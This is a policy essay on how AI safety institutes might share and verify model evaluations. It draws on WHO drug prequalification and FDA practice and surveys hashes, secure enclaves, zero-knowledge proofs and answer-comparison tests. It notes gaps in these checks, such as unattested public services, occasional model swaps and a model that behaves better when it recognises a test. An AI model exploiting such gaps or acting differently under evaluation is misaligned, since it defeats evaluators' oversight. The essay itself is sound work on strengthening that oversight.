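### The case for recognition, and the risk that a partner leaves

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that a model tested by one institute could gain credibility with all the network's members. That would save the institutes from repeating tests and spare developers cost and bureaucracy. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) similarly argues that, in trade, proving a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive.

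At present developers would save little, because most of these institutes can't require a test. The gain in knowledge could be larger, because the American and British institutes have tested closed models with the filters off, and most other members have no comparable access.

But Adan and colleagues warn that developers may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will pass the results on. Governments may also want to keep findings about cyberattacks to themselves. Both problems are worst for the most dangerous models, whose results other countries most need.

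A partner may also pull out. *Safer together* recommends that institutes specialise, but warns that relying on each other in critical areas could be very damaging if political shifts or diplomatic tensions ended the cooperation. The article predates the network's first meeting in November 2024, and the American order that cut off foreign users of Mythos in June 2026 has made its warning more persuasive.

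The drug agreement makes withdrawal less disruptive. A side that suspends an authority must explain why in writing and discuss how the problem could be fixed, and it normally continues to accept the authority's earlier reports. An AI agreement should copy these rules. Each institute would also need to keep enough staff to run some tests of its own, so that it could check its partners' work and keep operating if one of them left.

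Most AI institutes would currently fail the drug regulators' criteria. The British institute lacks the required legal powers, the American centre's duty to promote American AI is a conflict of interest, and the EU AI Office has too few specialists. A network that recognised only measurements could drop the criteria on enforcement, but would still need those on conflicts of interest and resources.

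Membership limits recognition less for AI than for drugs. The network includes the United States, which produces most of the leading closed models, so recognition could cover some of the models that worry its members most. China is not a member, but members can test its open-weight models without a Chinese partner.

### When two institutes get different results

Suppose that two institutes test the same model's hacking skills. Each writes its own set of 40 tasks and gives the model five attempts at each task. At the first institute the model succeeds in 64 of 200 attempts, or 32%, and at the second in 48 of 200, or 24%. (The figures are invented.)

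A model that solves a task once will often solve it again, so the repeats add little information. It is safer to treat each result as coming from 40 tasks than from 200. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is then about

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 40 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 40) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

The 8-point gap is smaller than one standard error, so the results do not conflict. Even if all 200 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, and the gap would still be below the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

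But the results don't show that the institutes are equally good at testing, either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +28 points, so the first institute's method might really produce scores 20 points higher. Two very small tests would hardly ever conflict, however badly one institute worked.

To show equivalence, the institutes would have to agree beforehand on the largest difference they could tolerate, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. GLM-5.2's scores on ExploitBench differed by nearly three points between two reports that the American centre helped to write, so a limit below that would be unrealistic. If the institutes chose a limit of 5 points and used separate sets of tasks, each would need about 1,400 tasks, compared with the 41 in ExploitBench, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if their methods were equally good.

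Using the same tasks would help a great deal, because neither institute could get a harder set by chance. If the gap between their pass rates on a single task has a standard deviation of 20 points, about 140 shared tasks would give the same chance of passing. With 40 shared tasks, the standard error would be about 3 points, so a gap of 8 points would be a good reason to look for a difference in the set-ups.

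The FDA explains that an inspection is a snapshot, so two inspectors who visit a plant at different times may each report correctly and still disagree. AI institutes can trace a disagreement more easily, because they can run the same weights with the same settings, exchange transcripts, and change one thing at a time until they find the cause.

The trial should include several models, because institutes that agree on a weak model may disagree on a strong one if only one of them knows how to bring out its full ability. Preferably, a third party would hide a skill in one of the models for both institutes to find. Each institute should also watch the other at work, as the FDA did in Europe. The institutes would have to repeat the trial much more often than every five or six years, since a method that worked on last year's models may miss what the next ones can do.

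## WHO prequalification: using a shared assessment

Mutual recognition requires two authorities that can each inspect well, and most countries lack such an authority. According to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026), 70% of countries have inadequate or weak oversight of medicines and vaccines. A small country that imports nearly all its medicines can't inspect the factories that make them, and few manufacturers would lose much business if it rejected their drugs.

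The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, does part of the work for such countries. Its prequalification programme assesses medicines, vaccines, diagnostic tests, mosquito nets and other products, and publishes a list of those that pass. The programme began in 1987 to advise UNICEF, the UN children's agency, on which vaccines to buy. WHO added medicines in 2001, when cheap generic HIV drugs were coming onto the market, mostly from India. The list now has more than 1,700 products.

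### How a medicine gets onto the list

WHO first publishes an invitation that lists the medicines it wants by ingredient and dose. Manufacturers can apply only for those medicines, as Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* explains. They then send WHO a dossier much like the one they would send to the FDA.

Many of the assessors come from national regulators. At recent sessions, 67% were from low- and middle-income countries, according to WHO's annual report for 2025, *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Staff from Zimbabwe's regulator have joined both dossier reviews and plant inspections (*Efficient regulatory approval of two novel HIV prevention interventions*). The programme therefore trains some of the people who will later rely on its reports.

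Inspectors visit the plant on a date agreed in advance. WHO carried out 186 inspections in 2025, but 50 were desk reviews, which draw on the findings of regulators it trusts. WHO can also shorten the dossier review if one of those regulators has already approved the product. It used this route to list lenacapavir, a new HIV drug, in 36 days.

Manufacturers put up with all this so that they can sell to UN agencies and other international purchasers, which spend billions of dollars a year on health products. The Global Fund, which pays for much of the world's HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, lets countries spend its money only on medicines that meet its quality policy. A medicine for these diseases meets the policy if WHO has prequalified it or a regulator with recognised standards has authorised it. For a generic manufacturer without American or European approval, prequalification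 is the obvious way to reach these buyers. WHO has no legal power over the manufacturer, but the buyers' rule gives it something close to the FDA's leverage.

Prequalified medicines seem to be of better quality than others. *Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* cites a 2008 survey in which 3 of 83 prequalified medicines failed quality tests, compared with 29 of 48 others. Some of the difference may arise because good manufacturers are more likely to apply, but buyers can still use the list to choose medicines.

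### What a national authority receives

A place on the list doesn't allow a company to sell the medicine anywhere. Each country still has to register it, and many now do so through the collaborative registration procedure, which WHO first piloted in 2012. WHO (2016) sets out the steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to the national authority with the dossier that WHO approved, and agrees that WHO may share its reports.
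2. WHO gives the authority its full assessment and inspection reports and any laboratory results through a secure website. Normally no more than three named officials can log in, and they must sign confidentiality undertakings.
3. The authority checks that the product is the same one, with the same manufacturing process and specifications. It can then concentrate on what depends on local conditions, such as how long the medicine keeps.
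4. The authority decides within 90 days. It reports the decision to WHO within another 30 and explains any departure from WHO's conclusions.

The 90 days exclude any time the manufacturer takes to answer questions. The 2016 rules give the limit in calendar days, but WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* now gives it in working days, which would make it about 18 weeks.

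Because this is one-way reliance, nobody needs to spend years assessing the inspectors of a country like Zambia first. Zambia can also refuse a medicine that WHO has listed, so even governments that would never let WHO make the decision for them can accept the procedure. Their officials need the full reports because a pass mark alone would give them no basis for disagreeing.

### How much time it saves

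Slides from WHO (2017) give a median of 79 days to register a product, including the manufacturer's time, across 215 registrations between 2013 and May 2017. Rethink Priorities estimates that ordinary registration takes about two years, so the saving would be around 21 months.

National authorities report a smaller reduction in registration time. In *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*, Roldão Santos (2025) says most of them found that it fell by about 180 days. This figure appears to come from a sister procedure, in which WHO shares reports from regulators such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) instead of its own. None of these comparisons is controlled, because manufacturers choose which products to put through the procedure. Still, six months is a long time for a patient who needs the drug. The procedure has slowed recently, with authorities registering 53% of prequalified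 products on time in 2025, down from 69% the year before.

Zambia approved lenacapavir in 12 working days and Zimbabwe in 18, both with the help of the EMA's assessment, but those counts began only after the EMA had finished. South Africa received its own application in March 2025, while the EMA was still assessing the drug, and approved it at the end of October, a few days before Zambia. Zambia's regulator therefore had far less work to do, but its patients did not get an approved drug any sooner than South Africa's.

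### Donors, delay and shared errors

The programme depends on a few donors. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that the programme's budget was $30 million to $40 million a year. About half came from Unitaid, an international health funder, and a fifth from the Gates Foundation, and manufacturers' fees covered most of the rest. When governments cut health aid in 2025, the WHO department that runs the programme lost 35 experienced staff. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that WHO's whole budget for 2026–27 fell by 21% after the United States announced its withdrawal. WHO plans to raise fees to cover the programme's costs from 2028. That would protect the programme from donors' politics but make it more dependent on the companies it assesses.

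Prequalification is also slow. Medicines listed in 2025 took a median of 473 days. WHO's part took a median of 175 days, and manufacturers took much of the rest. A country that waits for the listing then adds its own 90 days.

The most serious weakness is that a mistake in a shared assessment reaches every country that relies on it. Papua New Guinea distributed only one prequalified brand of insecticide-treated mosquito net from 2007 to 2019. *Decreased bioefficacy of long-lasting insecticidal nets and the resurgence of malaria* reports that in tests of unused nets there, all 25 made before 2013 met WHO's standard for killing or disabling mosquitoes, but only 17% of 167 newer ones did. *Coating formulation change leads to inferior performance of long-lasting insecticidal nets* traces the decline to a change in the coating.

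The share of the population with malaria had fallen to 1% by 2014 and then rose again. The weaker nets probably contributed, although the tests can't show how much. The original assessment may have been right about the original net, but the assumption that later nets were the same was wrong, and it took a local test to find that out.

### Who would be the buyer?

A similar programme for AI would need a buyer whose business developers want. UN agencies, development banks and groups of governments could agree to buy AI services for clinics, schools and tax offices only from a shared list. A poor country would then not have to bargain with a developer on its own, just as it does not have to with a vaccine company.

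Such buyers would have less leverage than the Global Fund, because the leading AI developers earn most of their money in rich countries, whereas companies that make malaria drugs have few rich customers. An AI list would probably appeal first to developers that are trying to catch up and need a reputation, as WHO's list did to Indian generic manufacturers. The developers of the most dangerous models would need the AI list least. Like the EU's market rules, purchasing power does little about a model that only attackers abroad use.

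The buyer may also be too close to the seller. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million to bring AI into African health systems (Green, 2026, *Does the US officially bow out of the World Health Organization today?*). A foundation that pays for AI in several countries could insist on an independent assessment of every model it funds, but this would be awkward if its partner in the project made one of the models.

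*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes access to advanced chips as a different source of leverage. States could import the chips only if an international AI agency had certified their rules for frontier developers. This would put pressure on governments that need foreign chips, but little pressure on the United States, whose export controls the plan builds on.

### Who would hold the confidential report?

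Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko (2025), in *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device*, suggest that WHO could prequalify medical products built on generative AI. Developers would give WHO a confidential master file on the model's architecture, training data and development. WHO would audit the file, check the claimed performance and possibly attack the model to find its weaknesses. Regulators already share such confidential files about vaccine adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen a vaccine's effect.

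They don't think WHO should simply add AI to its list. A drug acts on much the same biology everywhere, but a model's performance changes with the data it receives and how people use it. Developers also update their models, so the version in use would soon differ from the listed one. WHO's first attempt at a standard, published in 2025 for software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, used a method for setting the size of validation studies that Mateen and colleagues consider out of date. WHO could therefore plausibly hold the files, but it would have to hire different assessors.

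Reports on frontier models would be dangerous, since they might describe successful jailbreaks. WHO shares its medicine and vaccine reports with 69 national authorities. If three officials at each had a login, about 200 people would have access. The organization holding the AI reports could share the test methods, scores and known failures in ordinary use with every participating authority, and let officials read the jailbreaks only on its own premises. Officials would then know less than a drug regulator does, but enough to question the main findings.

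The holder would also need a stricter rule on withdrawal. A drug manufacturer can leave WHO's procedure at any time, and the national authority must then stop using the reports. An AI developer could use the same right to hide a bad result. The holder should at least publish that a developer has withdrawn, and when.

### Testing a model in the country's own language

Drug regulators that rely on WHO's assessment still look at local storage conditions. For an AI model, the equivalents are the languages spoken in the country and the tasks it plans to use the model for. The network of AI institutes found safeguards slightly weaker outside English, but the ten languages it tested left out most of those spoken in Africa and Asia.

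Mateen and colleagues propose "bridging studies", small local studies that check whether the shared findings hold for a country's own population. Under their proposal, a country could skip the full technical review once it had confirmed that it was getting the certified version. They do not develop a test for languages, but a simple one would be cheap.

Suppose the shared assessment found that a model answered 2% of dangerous requests in English instead of refusing them. Zambia could ask native speakers of Bemba, one of its main languages, to write 200 such requests and grade the answers. They would expect about four failures if the rate in Bemba were also 2%, and about 20 if it were 10%. Zambia could order a fuller review if they found ten or more. With these invented rates, that rule would give a false alarm or miss the problem each less than 1% of the time, provided the requests were varied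 enough to count as separate tests.

Testing should cover more than safety refusals. If a clinic wants the model to advise nurses, local clinicians should write questions from the national treatment guidelines and mark the answers. Translating the original assessment's questions would make the results easier to compare, but would miss local diseases, drug names and slang. Countries that share a language could divide the work.

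Countries should repeat the test after each important update, because the mosquito nets had also passed their tests before the coating changed. Few countries are ready to do this. Mateen and colleagues found only one regulator in sub-Saharan Africa, Ghana's, that systematically reviews medical AI. They would let a country rely on the shared assessment only if its regulator could monitor the product in use.

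### A neutral international testing body

Some proposals go beyond medical AI. Just Security suggests creating a neutral technical agency whose assessments "all governments would defer to" and inviting China to help build it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agency that would grow out of the existing network of AI institutes. Besides monitoring safety, this agency would promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

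WHO doesn't ask governments to defer to its assessments, and a body that tests AI models probably couldn't get them to. Neither the United States nor China would let a foreign official decide whether a domestic model was safe. A testing body would have a better chance of being accepted if it published its findings and left the decisions to governments.

The usual objection is that the leading states wouldn't give even that body access. Drug prequalification avoids this problem because the manufacturers' governments usually want the exports. But a government that regards a frontier model as a military asset may gain more by keeping it from foreigners. Under the American order of June 2026, a testing body's foreign staff would have needed an export licence to use Mythos 5, even if Anthropic had invited them. The American withdrawal from WHO also suggests that Washington would not defer to a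 new agency for the sake of cooperation.

The objection is strong for closed models and weak for open-weight ones, which the body could download. But if the body tested only models it could download, it would publish mostly on Chinese models and little on the best American ones. Beijing would have good reason to call that biased. The body could reduce the problem by listing closed models as "not assessed", so that buyers didn't mistake a missing report for a pass.

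It could also copy the procedure that brought lenacapavir to Zambia, in which WHO passed on the EMA's reports. The British institute, for example, could test a closed American model and, with the developer's consent, send its full report to the international body, which would share it with countries without their own access to the model. The body would need assessors, preferably from several countries, who could challenge the report, and it would still depend on the British institute's fragile access. But the June order restricted use of the models, not reports about them, so countries could have kept using any report they already had.

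## Proving that the tested model is the one in use

The batch number on a box of tablets links it to the factory's records. American rules also require the manufacturer to keep enough of each batch to run the full set of tests at least twice, and to store it until a year after the expiry date. If in doubt, the regulator can buy the medicine in a pharmacy and compare it with the stored sample. After the generic-drug scandal of the late 1980s, the FDA also required laboratories that compare generics with the original drug to keep samples of the tablets they test, so that a firm can't submit one product for testing and sell another.

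Outsiders hold no sample of a closed model to compare with the one in use. The developer can replace the model in minutes without changing the name or web address that customers see. Even when ENISA tested Mythos 5, nobody said publicly which configuration the agency had.

Evaluators can link the tested model to the public one with a hash of the weights, a test inside a secure enclave, a mathematical proof of the score, or a statistical comparison of answers. The methods differ mainly in whom the evaluator has to trust.

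### A hash of the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size, even a terabyte of model weights, into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single number in it gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work out a model's weights from their hash.

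A developer can therefore commit to a model without revealing it:

1. Before testing starts, the developer publishes the hash in a dated public log.
2. The evaluator, or software that the evaluator trusts, computes the hash of the weights under test and checks that it matches.
3. After release, somebody with access to the developer's servers computes the hash of the weights in use.

If all three hashes match, the files are the same. Computing a hash takes almost no computing power, but the last step requires access that a foreign evaluator seldom has, because someone who can only send questions to a service can't compute the hash of the model that answers them. The method already works for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can compare their hash with the one an evaluator reports.

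A hash also covers only the files that go into it, so to reveal configuration drift, the developer would have to commit to the filters and tools as well as the weights. And a new hash doesn't show whether the change was harmless or dangerous. Companies often compress a model's weights to save money, which gives a new hash even if the answers hardly change.

### Testing inside an enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how outsiders can check what an enclave is running:

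1. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it.
3. The chip signs the list of hashes. This signed statement is an attestation. It includes a random number that the outsider has just supplied, so an old statement won't pass as a new one.
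4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it has inspected. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the software and should get the same hashes.
5. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

The evaluator can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The attestation proves which software ran, as long as the chip maker has kept its keys safe, the software has no serious flaw, and the chip maker and the cloud company don't collude.

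*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this from the test to public use. After the test, the enclave signs a statement that binds the score to the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, which goes into a public log. When the developer later offers the model to customers, it loads the weights into another enclave, which computes their hash and stops if it differs from the one in the log. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links it to the tested model and its score. A customer who gets a harmful answer could take the attestation to a regulator as evidence. An enclave can also compress the model and sign a statement that links the compressed model's hash to the original's.

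The prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion parameters on an Amazon enclave that could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. It produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a GPU. The paper reports an extra cost over a GPU of 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.

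Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which have removed most of the performance loss. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on Nvidia's H100 and found that the enclave reduced output by 15% for a single request and by less than 3% when the model handled 64 requests at once.

Model size is also less of an obstacle. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave across eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave, so they have an interest in the result. The enclave made ordinary use about 7% slower. With tools that record the model's activations, the slowdown was about 33%, mostly because the tools force the main processor to send instructions to the GPU one at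 a time over an encrypted link. An evaluator might well accept that delay to see the model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for such work, with controls on what leaves the enclave so that the evaluator can't extract the weights piece by piece.

### Two pilots

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the method with the UK institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions of the model and the data. The institute and Anthropic reviewed and approved the code. The enclave then loaded the real versions, ran the test and sent the result to the researcher.

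Even in the "real" versions, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving files and computing took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Charnock and colleagues also note the inconvenience of needing all the parties online at the same time.

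Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 and let outsiders test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the project. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

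The pilot shows that the method works on a real product, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal. In principle, a developer can black out secret parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Google decided that adapting Gemini's code to this rule would take too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation.

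This is tolerable if the aim is to keep test questions out of future training data, since Google has little reason to deceive partners it invited. An evaluator who suspects a developer of lying would need someone else to verify the attestation. The pilot also didn't cover Google's public service, so it doesn't prove that customers get the weights AVERI tested.

A few companies are working on that part. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Because not all AI chips fully support enclaves, Anthropic has explored a design in which a small trusted program decrypts the data and passes it to the chip.

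### A mathematical proof of the score

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores. The developer commits to its weights, much as with a hash, and expresses the model's calculations as a very large set of equations. It then runs the model on public test questions and computes a proof that the answers satisfy the equations for the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

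The checker has to trust the cryptography and the translation into equations, but not the developer, the cloud company or the chip maker, so a proof made on a Chinese chip is as good as one made on an American chip. But the proof doesn't show whether the test was a good one. Because South and colleagues used public questions, a developer could have trained on them and then proved that its model got a high score.

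The main obstacle has been speed. zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM takes 388 seconds to make the proof but only 2.4 seconds to check it.

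Proofs have become far faster since then. *Sable* (2026) presents a system that takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second for each parameter and token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. This makes it 40 to 64 times faster, though part of the improvement comes from better hardware. The system does not yet keep the weights secret. A rival system, FlashProve, keeps them secret and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second for each parameter that the model actually uses.

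Suppose that FlashProve's rate held for a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Proving a test with a million tokens would take

0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹¹ × 10⁶ = 56,000 seconds,

or about 16 hours on one machine. At zkLLM's rate it would take five weeks. A developer could afford 16 hours for an important benchmark. But nobody has yet demonstrated this on a leading closed model, and other systems are much further behind. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, still had to extrapolate some of its results to reach the size of GPT-2.

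For now, proofs suit test scores better than live public services, where every answer would need to be proved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that a leading system for proving whole answers handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine, while the small model that Cai and colleagues ran generated 117 tokens a second. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster spot check that takes milliseconds, but it covers only the values along a path through the network, and the developer has to reveal the weights on that path.

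### Comparing a service's answers with a reference copy

The cheapest method needs no help from the developer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from a public service and from a copy of the model that they run themselves. In their main tests they used 25 prompts, each the start of a passage from Wikipedia, and about ten answers per prompt from each source. They then compare answers to the same prompt in pairs and count the positions where both have the same token. If A is the average agreement between two answers, the distance between the service and the reference copy is

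D = A(service, service) + A(reference, reference) − 2 × A(service, reference).

If both run the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance alone, they repeat the calculation many times using only answers from the reference copy.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern). It almost always detected a completely different model, but detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Some of the 11 differed from the original as much as another company's model would, but compression or settings can cause a service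 to differ without any intent to deceive.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test. It caught compression in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. A program trained to recognise a compressed model's writing also did no better than chance. Looking for identical answers failed too, because none of the services they tried exactly matched their own copy of the model in 100 queries, even with randomness switched off. An evaluator should therefore measure the detection rate for the models it cares about instead of relying on a published rate.

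A model's next-word probabilities are much more informative than its text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses them to detect a single step of fine-tuning. But many services don't reveal them, and Anthropic's didn't in March 2025.

Tests that use only text are improving too. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares single answers from a service with many answers from a reference copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to produce, so it can detect a provider that uses a cheaper model only occasionally. In its own trials, it needed few queries and beat the earlier methods.

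The larger problem for a foreign evaluator is that it has no reference copy of a closed model. It can compare the service's current answers with earlier ones, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) does, but this only shows whether the model has changed since the first test. An evaluator with access before release could do better by storing the model's answers to a private set of prompts, then giving the public service the same prompts later. The stored answers would serve some of the same purpose as the drug laboratory's stored tablets. The settings and filters would have to match, because a difference in either could change the answers even if the model were the same. The method also works only if the service treats the evaluator like any other customer.

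### From the hash to the public service

Suppose a developer abroad is about to release a closed model, and an evaluator in London wants to know whether the public will get the version it tested. The table shows what happens to the model at each step.

| What happens | What the evaluator learns | How the developer could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a hash of the weights, filters and system prompt | Any later change to these files will change the hash | It may not intend to release these files, or may have left a component out |
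| An enclave computes the hash of the files it receives | The model under test is the one the developer committed to | Code that the evaluator could not inspect may affect the test |
| The enclave runs private questions and signs the score | This model earned this score | It may have entered a version tuned for tests, as Meta did with Llama 4 |
| The service opens without attestation | Nothing about which model is answering | Any model could be answering |
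| The service opens with an attestation for each answer | The evaluator's answers come from the tested files | Other customers or products may get a different version |
| The developer updates the model | The hash has changed | It may describe a large change as a small one |
| The evaluator compares public answers with stored ones | A complete swap would probably show up | A small or occasional change might not |

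Nor would any hash or attestation reveal a model that behaves better because it recognises a test.

The biggest gap is at launch. A developer can complete the first three steps, advertise its score and then run the public service on ordinary servers. To close this gap, a regulator would have to require attestation from the public service as well as the test, because otherwise the tested model might be one that nobody uses.

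Updates are the most awkward step because developers often have good reasons to change a filter quickly, for example after someone publishes a jailbreak. Requiring a full new test for every new hash would delay these repairs. American drug regulators require approval before a manufacturer makes a major change to how it produces a drug, but let it report minor changes once a year. An evaluator could similarly ask for a new test when the weights change and a short notice when a filter becomes stricter. The evaluator would still have to check some of the notices, since the developer decides which changes to call minor.

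### Who made the chip?

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that made the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the chips in these pilots, are all American, as is Amazon, whose enclaves Schnabl and colleagues used.

For a British evaluator testing an American model, this matters little unless the American government wants to deceive the British one. A Chinese developer that puts its weights into an American enclave has more to fear, because the enclave protects them only if the chip maker and the cloud company don't collude, and both may answer to a government that would like to see the weights. An American evaluator would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of checks built into chips. It suggests research on scanning finished chips to see whether their layout matches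 the published design, which might reveal a backdoor.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that current enclaves can support some checks but are unlikely to withstand attacks by every state. The experts it consulted disagreed about whether better chips could do so. Optimists thought such a system could go into large-scale production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was impossible.

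Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that each side can rely on the attestation it trusts. If an American and a Chinese chip both confirmed a score, it could be false only if both makers had cheated or failed. But both chips would then hold the weights and the questions, and a flaw in either chip could expose them. The arrangement therefore suits a model whose weights are not very sensitive, and the developer of a leading closed model would probably refuse it.

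A neutral data centre could help with secrecy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose one that rival states would inspect together and then use for confidential checks. They would also install simple, single-purpose devices in ordinary data centres. These devices would be easier to examine than an AI chip with billions of parts. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in the chip maker, so they may eventually be most useful between countries that don't trust each other's hardware.

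None of this overrides export law. The American order of June 2026 would have applied to a foreign evaluator who queried Mythos 5 in an enclave, even if the evaluator never saw the weights.

### What evaluators can use now

Reviews from 2024 and 2025 suggest that most technical methods of verification aren't ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what a data centre computes, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies), and states could use them with little preparation. The other three use security features in chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. A determined state could probably get around these three until researchers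 solve several hard problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects most technical methods to need years of research, but says physical access can often replace them. For example, an inspector inside the data centre could compute the hash of the running model instead of relying on a remote attestation.

These reviews mostly consider a state determined to cheat. A company that wants to convince a foreign customer or an allied government is an easier case, and the technology for it has improved since the reviews were published. Evaluators have now tested a commercial model in an enclave and run a very large one across eight GPUs. The largest models will need enclaves that span many machines, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the results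 for voluntary standards.

An evaluator could therefore ask today that every published result include a hash of the weights and a list of the active filters. It could also ask a cooperative developer to run the most sensitive tests in an enclave, with someone other than the developer verifying the attestation. After release, the evaluator could send test questions to the public service every week from an ordinary account, at a cost of a few dollars. That would catch a company that had quietly switched to a very different model, and the company would know that someone was checking, though it would not stop a hostile state.

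## The United States and China: checking a rival's developers

A hostile government could help its developers evade most of the checks described so far. Yet the FDA has inspected drug plants in China for more than twenty years, including during trade wars and spying scandals. It has done this without any agreement to accept Chinese inspections in place of its own.

### Drug inspections between rivals

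In December 2007 the US health department and China's drug regulator signed an agreement on the safety of drugs and medical devices. It required Chinese makers of listed products to register with their own regulator before exporting to America. Each side also promised to warn the other about dangerous goods and to help with inspections. The FDA opened an office in Beijing in November 2008.

The heparin crisis began within weeks of the signing. The agreement gave the FDA no leverage over the Chinese traders who refused full inspections, and the FDA gained that leverage only with the 2012 law on obstructed inspections.

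Chinese law has since made an inspector's work riskier. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Because the FDA also enforces the law, a cautious factory manager might hesitate to hand over copies of batch records. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, extended the definition of spying from state secrets to other documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", but does not define those interests.

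It is hard to tell how much these laws have reduced inspections. FDA drug inspections in China fell 46% between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2023, compared with 30% in India, but the new spying law was in force for only the last three months of that period. The pandemic and the FDA's staff vacancies probably explain more of the fall than the laws do, although worries about such laws also made the jobs in China harder to fill.

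Inspections continue because Chinese manufacturers want to sell to Americans and American hospitals need the medicines. China's regulator also inspects foreign plants that supply Chinese patients, so Beijing would find it awkward to reject the practice altogether.

### Does AI have a similar mutual interest?

Very little trade of this kind exists in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, and Chinese developers reach Americans largely by giving their models away, so neither government could get inspectors into the other's companies by threatening to close its market.

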